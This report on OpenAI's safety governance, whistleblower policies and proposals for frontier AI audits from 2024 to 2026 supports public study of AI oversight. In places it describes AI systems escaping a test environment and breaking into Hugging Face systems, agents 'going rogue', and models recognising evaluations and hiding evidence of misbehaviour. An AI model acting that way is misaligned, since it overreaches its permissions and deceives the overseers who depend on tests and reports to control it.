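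Brundage was less critical than Leike. According to Newsio's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns* (2024), he left mainly because he expected his research to have more impact outside OpenAI, wanted to be less biased, and had done much of what he came to do. He also mentioned constraints on what he could publish. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, but Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes him as adding that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this.

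His exit fits Hirschman's worry that the people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave. OpenAI lost an adviser whose job was to tell it when it was unprepared. He later argued for outside scrutiny as a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, but he could no longer do so in OpenAI's own meetings.

### What became of the committee

By April 2025, only two of the five employees who originally sat on the committee still held the same or similar jobs, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist. OpenAI had moved the head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to other work in July 2024, days before the senators first wrote. John Schulman, the head of alignment science, left for Anthropic in August, and Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, left in November. Madry's successor at preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had also stepped down by April 2025.

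OpenAI described this as reorganisation. Its spokesperson told Obsolete that a Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee with rotating leadership, had taken over internal safety governance. The company named the group's chair but not its other members.

The board committee remained and gained power. In February 2025 OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) again listed the committee's authority to delay a release. That October the company finished a restructuring that made its commercial arm a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to the restructuring. The committee became a committee of the nonprofit's board, with the right to require safety measures, including a halt to releases. Its chair may not sit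 on the corporation's board.

Two state officials obtained those powers, which are stronger than anything OpenAI gave the committee in 2024. OpenAI needed the officials' consent to restructure, so refusing them would have put the restructuring at risk.

The committee appears to have used its authority. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. This evidence comes from the *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) of Not For Private Gain, a coalition that monitors the restructuring and is generally critical of it. The coalition welcomed the delays but pointed out that nobody outside knows when or why they happened. The public learned of them through testimony in a lawsuit, which suggests that the committee's work is not very visible.

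Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, although its members are part-time directors. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

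Later the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later advised the American government on testing models. He is a member of the Foundation's board but only an observer on the corporation's board, and he recuses himself from OpenAI matters in his government role. The committee now has a member with the long experience to judge technical safety arguments, but he too serves as a director and publishes nothing in that role.

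### What became of the promised compute

OpenAI's four-year compute pledge from 2023 runs until July 2027, but the team that was to receive the compute has not existed since May 2024. OpenAI does not seem to have published how much compute it has put toward the pledge. OpenAI's defence is that the work continues elsewhere. Lopatto and Field (2026) report Kolter's testimony that other teams were doing some of the research of Superalignment and AGI Readiness. They put the number of people working on safety at about 200. That total includes people who build guardrails, write rules for the models' behaviour and investigate misuse, so we can't tell from it whether the long-term research grew or shrank.

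In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced safeguards that would add an average of 20% to the compute needed for some parts of training, Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Most of the extra compute runs AI models that monitor other models during training and testing. This is a substantial expense for safety, but it is not the 20% research budget that OpenAI promised in 2023.

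### What became of the time for testing

OpenAI was already testing its models quickly before most of the changes of 2024. Its staff had nine days to check the safety of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, according to Fortune's sources. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." People involved blamed the short testing time on competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

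OpenAI disputed this account. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the description of reduced testing was not "very fair". The comparison with GPT-4 may be uneven, because the six months seem to cover the whole testing period, while the days seem to be the time given to particular testers. Faster tests can be just as good when a computer can score the results, but they are less likely to be adequate when an evaluator must first work out how to get a new model to show an ability.

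METR said it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model take actions, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. More effort would probably have produced higher scores, so the results may have understated what o3 could do. METR added that testing before release was not enough to manage risk on its own, so a longer test would have solved only part of the problem.

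That same April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The company also published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, broadly welcomed the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He noted that it had dropped a promise to test versions of its models that it had trained further in dangerous subjects such as bioengineering. Without such tests, it is harder to know what someone determined to misuse a model could get from it.

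OpenAI nonetheless slowed development of a model called Astra under the framework in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI reached that judgement through its own internal evaluations. The framework also provides for third parties to run evaluations. A separate document, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". Not For Private Gain notes that a breach of this second document can bring penalties under California law. OpenAI's firmer commitment to outside testing is therefore in the framework, which the law does not enforce.

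Outside evaluators' access improved in other ways. For GPT-5, in the summer of 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about how it had built and tested the model. The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025). By June 2026 METR could read a model's raw chain of thought, and by November Transluce had six weeks on site. If the resignations of 2024 had caused these improvements, they should have come soonest after the resignations, while the embarrassment was recent. Instead, within a year testers were complaining of shorter deadlines. The larger improvements came later, long after most of those who resigned had left, when OpenAI had other reasons to let evaluators in.

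## What did the "right to warn" letter ask for, and what came of it?

On June 4, 2024, less than three weeks after Jan Leike left OpenAI, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known academics in AI, endorsed the letter. Six of the OpenAI signatories, including all four who still worked there, stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The anonymity of all four current OpenAI employees fits the letter's complaint that employees feared retaliation, though thirteen people can't speak for the staff of two companies.

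Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI had backed down on those agreements in May, so it had already begun to do part of what the letter asked.

### What the four principles would require

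The letter called on companies to commit to four principles. Under the first, a company could not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with money the critic had already earned. On a natural reading, it also could not exclude critics from a tender offer, an organised sale in which employees of a private company can sell their shares. The principle covers only criticism related to risk, so a company could still forbid a former employee from mocking its products.

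The letter also asked companies to provide an anonymous channel for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". The anonymity would have to be verifiable, so that staff wouldn't have to take the company's word that it couldn't identify them.

The third principle is to support a culture of open criticism, which a company can't do with a written policy alone. Staff could raise concerns with the public as well as with those three recipients, as long as they protected trade secrets.

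Under the last principle, a company should not punish an employee who publishes confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. This is the most demanding principle, and the only one that would require a company to tolerate a leak.

The signatories did not ask labs to let outsiders test their models or review their safety practices. The independent organisation would receive whatever employees chose to send, but would have no right to use a model, request documents or publish an assessment. A company could therefore honour all four principles without admitting an evaluator, or admit evaluators and still gag its staff. Outside evaluation and free speech for staff do help each other, since employees who can speak freely can tell evaluators what management has left out. But the signatories presented staff as a stopgap, writing that while governments lacked effective oversight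 of the labs, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

### Risks that no law forbids

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken a law. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's general statute protects employees in every industry who reasonably believe their information shows a legal violation and who report it to a government agency or to someone with authority over them.

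Suppose a researcher at a California lab finds that a new model gives expert help with making a biological weapon, and the company plans to release it with weak safeguards. If no law forbids the release, the researcher has no violation to report, and the general whistleblower statute does not stop the company from firing them for reporting the danger. New York's law also protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

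Telling the employer first can also leave a gap in whistleblowers' legal protection. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites a Supreme Court ruling that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial law, does not protect whistleblowers from retaliation if they report only inside the company and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### What the labs have granted

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains the fullest comparison of the labs' whistleblowing policies, with evidence up to early June 2026. The institute rated each company from 0 to 10 on 29 features of its policy. The averages were 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google DeepMind, 5.4 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Meta and 1.0 for xAI. The ratings rely partly on companies' survey answers, and the institute gave a zero wherever it had no information. Some of xAI's zeros may therefore reflect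 secrecy, since xAI said it had a policy but had not published it, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

| Lab | Gag clauses | Anonymous channel | Open criticism | Last-resort disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dropped, except where both sides agree not to disparage each other | Yes; staff may also go to public authorities | Confidentiality clauses can limit some public statements | Protected only in the EU, within limits set by law |
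| Anthropic | Renounced for severance agreements in July 2024 | Yes; staff may also report to outside AI safety bodies | No publicly reported retaliation between mid-2025 and June 2026 | No protection found |
| Google DeepMind | High rating for exempting safety reports, but no public policy | No anonymous two-way channel found; staff may report to outside AI safety bodies | An engineer says Google dismissed him for protesting against military work; Google disputes this | Full marks, based on the company's own account |
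| Meta | No exemption found | Yes; a process for catastrophic AI risks was still in development | Enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director | No protection found |
| xAI | No information found | No anonymous two-way channel found; xAI says staff may tell government agencies about imminent threats | Little evidence either way | No information found |

The labs have moved furthest on gag clauses, but Meta is a clear exception. It obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The case may fall outside the letter's wording about risk because the book is about her time at the company, but a Meta researcher thinking of speaking out would probably take note of it.

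The differences among the top three averages mean little. The institute gave OpenAI a zero for anonymous two-way communication, but OpenAI's policy (2026) states that the company can write back to people who report anonymously through its Integrity Line. Changing that zero to a ten would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with the other two.

OpenAI had its Integrity Line before the letter but published the written policy afterwards, first in a three-page version in October 2024 and then in a 13-page one in January 2026. Transformer had criticised the earlier arrangement because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The newer policy puts the Compliance team in charge.

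The policy also treats safety concerns differently from misconduct. If an employee reports fraud, the company assigns an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews people. If an employee reports that a model is unsafe, Compliance consults experts to check whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It may then conclude that the decision was properly made, or send the matter to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. The process is reasonable for technical disagreements, but an employee who thinks the right people made a bad decision may be unable to pursue the concern further. AIWI found that the policy gives employees no right of appeal and no way to take a concern directly to the committee.

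No lab clearly offers the independent expert body proposed in the letter. Anthropic and Google DeepMind come closest, with full marks for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators. OpenAI received a zero. Its policy lets staff go to any public authority without telling the company first, but does not mention an independent technical organisation.

The policies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta received full marks for protecting staff who report that the company has deliberately deceived outside evaluators, regulators or the public. OpenAI's received two out of ten. In its survey answer, OpenAI included breaches of its safety framework and pressure to compromise safety standards, but not misleading communications to outsiders. Evaluators who depend on documents selected by a company have good reason to want its employees to have this protection.

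OpenAI's survey answer on public disclosure doesn't match its policy. The institute asked whether companies protected staff who went to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels failed. OpenAI gave the strongest answer, "Full", but added that its policy specifically protects disclosures to agencies that enforce the law. The policy mentions protection for going to the media only in its appendix for the European Union, where the law requires that protection in limited circumstances.

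### The campaign to publish the policies

On July 30, 2025, AIWI, the nonprofit that has surveyed lab employees, launched a campaign for the labs to publish their whistleblowing policies. Only OpenAI had done so by then, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). AIWI's open call quotes the "right to warn" letter's demand for an anonymous process, so the campaign at least drew arguments from the letter.

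Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Anthropic has not published its internal policies on other misconduct. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called Anthropic the first lab to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That seems generous, because California had already passed a law requiring large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law took effect two weeks later, though it did not require developers to publish their policies.

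OpenAI's longer policy of January 2026 at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations. By the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still had not published a full policy.

AIWI also wants the labs to publish figures such as how many reports they receive, how many people report anonymously and how many suffer retaliation. No lab does so regularly, although Anthropic has given METR some information about how staff use its system. Without these figures, it is hard to know whether a well-written policy works. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, one lab insider expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences", and another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. These are only a few selected quotations, so they don't establish how common the fear is.

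There is some evidence from other industries that reporting internally is risky. AIWI cites figures that about 75% of successful whistleblowers at the Securities and Exchange Commission had first reported inside their company, and that 95% of the retaliation cases the commission documented involved people who had done so. If both figures described the same population, telling the employer first would make retaliation about six times as likely:

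(0.95 / 0.75) / (0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 6.3.

But they describe different groups, and an employer can't easily punish someone it doesn't know about. The calculation still suggests why staff might value an outside recipient, even at a company that promises not to retaliate.

### California's SB 53 and the federal bill

California went some way towards closing the gap that the letter described. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026, protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk even when nobody has broken a law. The risk must be that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

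- give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" have this protection. LawAI thinks that phrase probably covers most people who work on safety, but a court may have to decide. Any employee can report a breach of SB 53 itself, for example if a large developer makes a materially false statement about its safety practices. Neither provision protects contractors, though labs often hire them to test models.

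The law turns parts of the letter into legal duties. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that developers may not use a contract to stop protected disclosures. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their directors every quarter. These three duties apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company that LawAI could publicly identify as meeting both conditions.

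The law protects staff who report a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not those who report it to a journalist or an independent evaluator. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken a law, so a protected warning might not lead to any action. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a tiny sum for a company of that size, although an employee can also sue for damages.

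The San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that legislators also removed a provision for third-party audits, which would have checked whether companies followed their own safety plans. The whistleblower protections survived in a narrower form. The result resembles OpenAI's changes in 2024, when staff won better ways to complain but little outside scrutiny. According to The Information, several AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, have lobbied against bills that would protect whistleblowers, on the grounds that trade secrets could leak. Anthropic nonetheless endorsed SB 53 shortly before it became law.

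Congress has not passed an equivalent. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would forbid employers to retaliate against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Three Democrats and two other Republicans joined him, and 22 groups backed the bill the following month, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists no later step. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to widen the pending proposals. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

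In October 2026, three members of the House introduced a separate bill to protect whistleblowers at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction. *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Jan Schakowsky's office, says the bill would cover disclosures about former workplaces as well as current ones, which matters to people who speak out only after they leave.

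### Secrets and mistaken warnings

Labs do have secrets they should protect. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and argues that its technology matters to American national security. Safety staff also know some dangerous information, such as a reliable way to get a model to help with a weapon, and a public warning that included the method could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

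Staff can also be wrong. A researcher may not know about a safeguard another team is building, or may treat an uncertain forecast as fact. OpenAI's policy asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent and after real debate, because disagreement alone does not show that something has gone wrong. A rival or journalist who receives a mistaken warning may be unable to check it, and the damage to the company may be hard to undo.

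The signatories anticipated much of this. They agreed that trade secrets should be protected and that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They also agreed that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it before going public. But the letter does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. An employee deciding alone could be wrong about that too, and a company will nearly always think its own process is good enough.

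The anonymous channel is the most useful of the letter's proposals because an independent recipient with technical expertise could check a concern before the public heard it, while keeping the company's secrets. The labs have not fully adopted such a channel. Under the letter's terms, staff at a lab without one remain free to go to the public.

In practice, the company usually decides first what is confidential. OpenAI and Leopold Aschenbrenner disagreed about this in 2024, and the company is now in a dispute with three safety researchers whom it fired in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously put questions to independent experts. The insiders must not reveal confidential information, so the experts can probably judge only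 whether a concern sounds plausible, not whether it is true of a particular model.

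## What have former lab employees asked lawmakers to require?

Former lab employees have asked lawmakers for more than protection for people who speak up. Some want mandatory testing, which would show what a model can do. Others want audits, which would check whether a company follows its safety rules and describes them honestly. Former employees also commonly ask for transparency rules, which would make a company publish information about itself, whether or not anyone checks it. When OpenAI tried to restructure in 2025, former employees asked a court and two state officials to keep the company under its nonprofit's control.

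### Testing and audits

On September 17, 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing to get "insiders' perspectives" on AI oversight. Hendrix (2024), in *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*, lists four witnesses. William Saunders had worked at OpenAI, Margaret Mitchell at Google and David Evan Harris at Meta. Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until the fight over Sam Altman's firing in November 2023, but had never been on a lab's staff.

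Saunders wanted the law to require third-party testing before and after a model is deployed. In the *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he added that the results "must be shared" but did not specify with whom. He also supported an independent oversight body and mandatory transparency, both of which Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had already proposed.

*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) puts more weight on audits. Toner suggested that Congress require them for some AI systems and set up a federal authority to license the auditors. Developers of high-stakes systems would also have to disclose their safety tests, their internal use of models and any real-world incidents. She sees audits as a middle ground between total secrecy and total transparency, because a company can show confidential material to a vetted outsider without making it public. Licensing would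 also settle who decides whether an auditor is competent, which Saunders had left open.

Eight days before the hearing, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had publicly supported SB 1047, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The California legislature had passed the bill, which covered the safety of the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of September to sign or veto it. The employees argued that companies could feasibly test whether their most powerful models might cause severe harm, and should adopt reasonable safeguards. They did not single out audits, but the bill they endorsed included an audit clause.

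### Transparency

In October 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, published a proposal in *Time* with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047. They disagreed about how dangerous AI was likely to become and looked for measures that made sense either way. Under their proposal, companies would tell the public when a model still in development showed a major new ability. They would also publish the goals and rules they were training the model to follow, and their arguments that it was safe.

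None of this requires an evaluator, which is probably why Ball could support it. Disclosure is a small burden on a company compared with an audit, and it gives a regulator no say over the company's products.

### Keeping OpenAI's nonprofit in control

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, offered a brief to the court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. OpenAI was then planning to end its nonprofit's control of the business, which the twelve argued would violate the company's mission. They also said that OpenAI had used the nonprofit structure to recruit them and that its leaders had assured staff the structure was essential. If they are right, OpenAI had a reason to make a promise about governance, because it helped the company hire people, but had less reason to keep it once they had joined.

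Later that month, about ten former employees joined academics and nonprofit leaders in signing the first open letter from the coalition Not For Private Gain. They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in charge.

This demand is the furthest from external evaluation, because a nonprofit board can refuse to admit outside evaluators just as a commercial one can. The former employees argued that directors with a legal duty to the public would be more willing to delay a dangerous product, and that state officials could enforce that duty.

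| Intervention | Main demand | Would outsiders examine the lab? | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders, September 2024 | Third-party tests before and after deployment | Yes | No federal law |
| Toner, September 2024 | Audits of some systems, licensed auditors and wide disclosure | Yes | No federal law |
| Employees' statement on SB 1047, September 2024 | Signature of the bill | Yes, under its audit clause | Veto |
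| Kokotajlo and Ball, October 2024 | Publication of abilities, training goals and safety arguments | No | Similar but weaker duties in California and New York |
| Court brief and Not For Private Gain letter, April 2025 | Continued control by OpenAI's nonprofit | No | The nonprofit kept control, with conditions from two states |

### What insiders know

Saunders told the senators that for long periods OpenAI had security weaknesses that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. An outside expert who tests a model over an API can't discover such weaknesses. Toner, a former OpenAI director, gave a firsthand account of problems that outsiders could only suspect. She said that internal safeguards had proved fragile once money was at stake, and that launch dates at some companies determined how much safety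 work got done.

She also listed competition for talent among the pressures that push companies to move fast. Labs compete fiercely for top researchers, and in her view they can attract them only by looking like the hottest place to do cutting-edge work. This weakens the idea that the talent market favours scrutiny, because a lab that delays a model for an audit may please its safety staff but lose people who want to work on the newest system.

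Inside knowledge goes out of date quickly, though. Saunders had left OpenAI about seven months before he testified. He warned that its new o1 model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, but OpenAI had released o1 after he left and had published that assessment itself. Kokotajlo had been gone for more than two years when he spoke to another Senate subcommittee in September 2026. In his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he cited a public statement by OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam to show how far staff now depended on AI models to understand their own work. Selsam wrote that he barely looked at raw code any more.

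Insiders' forecasts also deserve less deference than their observations. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. He knows how Google handled a Pentagon contract because he sent its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed terms and safeguards. His work there gave him no comparable evidence about a takeover, which nobody has seen. The companies' current representatives have no better figure. When the speaker of the New York City Council asked four of them to quantify the worst-case risk, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know and that 1%, 10% and 20% would all be unacceptable.

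Another problem is that people who quit over safety are more worried than those who stay. This matters a lot for claims about a company's culture, but little for a claim such as Saunders's about access controls, which an auditor could check against the company's records.

### What happened to the audit clauses

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. From 2026, developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have seen unredacted material and reported on breaches of the law and the company's internal controls. The company would have published a redacted version of the report and given the state's attorney general access to the full one. The audit clause did not require anyone to repeat the company's safety tests.

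Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he credited it with drawing attention to the threats from AI but objected to regulating models by their cost and size, since a small model used for something sensitive might be more dangerous than a large one. He did not object to audits. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) opened with complaints about unrealistic guarantees, liability, rules on identifying customers and a duty to be able to shut models down, rather than audits. The audit clause seems to have failed because of objections to other parts of the bill.

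SB 53 is a better test because legislators cut its audit clause and passed the rest. The July 2025 draft would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor each year from 2030 to assess whether they had followed their published safety plans. Legislators removed the clause before the final votes that September. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for the plans and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Without an auditor, the public has to rely on the company's account, the reports it must file about serious incidents, and any employee willing to report a breach. Legislators also strengthened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths, in the version the Assembly analyzed, to 50 deaths or serious injuries in the final law.

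New York followed much the same course. The first draft of the RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced in March 2025, required an annual independent audit, but the version the legislature passed in June did not. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

Both states kept the requirement to publish but dropped the requirement to allow audits. One reason may be that in 2025 there were few qualified auditors and no agreed standard for an audit, so opponents could argue that the clause would impose costs without giving much assurance. The advisers whom Newsom appointed after his veto favoured third-party assessment alongside transparency, but the clause was still dropped from SB 53.

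### How much influence did former employees have?

The larger group's statement on SB 1047 could only have influenced Newsom's decision, because it came after the legislature's final votes. He vetoed the bill 20 days after the statement. The state Senate had first approved the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, and Kokotajlo and Saunders had published a letter supporting it in August, about a week before the final votes.

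The employees were also a small part of the campaign. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the sponsors' list of supporters, which includes more than 70 academics, 180 artists, several large unions and the 4,000 people who called the governor's office in a month. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that more than 130 startup founders and the startup incubator Y Combinator signed a letter warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Even among lab staff, 120 current and former employees from four companies was a modest number.

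Companies kept lobbying the following year. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom on OpenAI's behalf to treat companies that had joined federal or international arrangements as complying with California's rules. This does not show that the letter removed the audit clause, but companies got the lighter duties they wanted, while former employees did not get the independent checks they had asked for. Industry lobbying is the more likely explanation for the difference.

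The OpenAI restructuring went better for the former employees. In May 2025, less than two weeks after the Not For Private Gain letter, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control, which was close to what the signatories had asked for. The announcement mentioned OpenAI's discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The signatories had help, including from Musk's lawsuit, a coalition of Californian charities, and Meta, which had commercial reasons to want the restructuring blocked. Unlike with SB 1047, OpenAI needed the consent of the officials who received the letter, and the former employees could tell those officials what the company had promised its staff.

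### From asking for audits to designing them

No one was ready to carry out the audits, which had weakened the audit clauses. Miles Brundage worked on this problem after leaving OpenAI in October 2024. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that develops standards and policies for auditing frontier labs but does not sell audits. Fortune reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million and that its donors included current and former lab employees below executive rank. Donating lets staff support outside scrutiny without resigning or confronting a manager, but it doesn't oblige any lab to cooperate.

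In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and his co-authors propose that auditors get secure access to non-public information so they can verify a company's claims about safety and security and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. They define four levels of assurance. Level 1, the lowest, is roughly an audit of particular systems over a limited period. At level 4, auditors would monitor a company continuously and could rule out deliberate deception by the company, which might be enough for rival countries to rely on in a treaty. They recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as an early goal for the most advanced ones. The upper levels need methods that do not exist yet.

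This is more precise than anything in the 2024 testimony. A legislator who wants "third-party audits" can now specify what the auditor should see and how much confidence the result should give. Brundage also hopes insurers, investors and large customers will demand audits before the law requires them, which would make the proposal less dependent on legislatures. But a customer may care more about whether a product leaks data than about whether a lab could lose control of a model it uses internally.

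### Former staff who disagree

Some former lab employees have opposed mandates. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, one of the two groups that became Google DeepMind, opposed SB 1047 because it regulated a general technology rather than its harmful uses. He argued that an electric motor can go into a blender or a bomb, and that it makes no sense to hold the motor's maker responsible for the bomb. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and left in late 2025, made a similar argument. Their argument is strong for ordinary misuse but weaker for a model that causes harm inside the lab training it, where there is no separate user to regulate.

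Other former insiders want strong rules but doubt that evaluations will work. Kokotajlo told the Senate in 2026 that AI systems' behaviour in evaluations would soon provide "almost no evidence" of how they would behave in new situations, because the systems increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated. He added that their written reasoning was becoming less informative, and that systems skilled at hacking might cover up evidence of misbehaviour. His main example was the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that had apparently received reasonable scores on alignment tests.

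We can put rough numbers on this worry. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that a safe model passes a given test 95% of the time. If a misaligned model passes only 30% of the time, then after a pass the chance that the model is misaligned falls to about 3%:

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.034.

If the misaligned model recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 9.5%, so we learn almost nothing from the test. These figures are invented, but they show how a law could require a test that nearly every model passes without making the public safer.

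Toner agreed in 2024 that the science of measuring AI risk was "extremely immature", with no neutral method for settling disagreements between experts. She wanted government to fund the science and support the auditing profession at the same time, because companies were building and selling the systems anyway. Companies often argue instead that the immature science is a reason to wait. Her position seems right for audits that check records, security and whether a company kept its promises, because these checks don't depend on a model behaving the same way in a test as it does in use. A rule that lets a company sell a model because the model passed a test is harder to defend.

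*More likely than not that humanity loses control* (Stan, 2026) reports that at the New York hearing, Turner criticised Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded oversight body. His concern about independence also applies to SB 1047, under which each developer would have chosen its own auditor.

### The requests of late 2026

Kokotajlo's two recommendations to the Senate on September 30, 2026, went beyond his proposal with Ball. He still wanted transparency, but now also objected to limits on investigators. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents in which groups of AI agents had gone rogue at the company, and had given it six days on the premises. Kokotajlo also proposed moving computing power away from AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of their compute for it, and suggested about 10% instead. An audit would not achieve that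 reduction, but someone would have to verify it.

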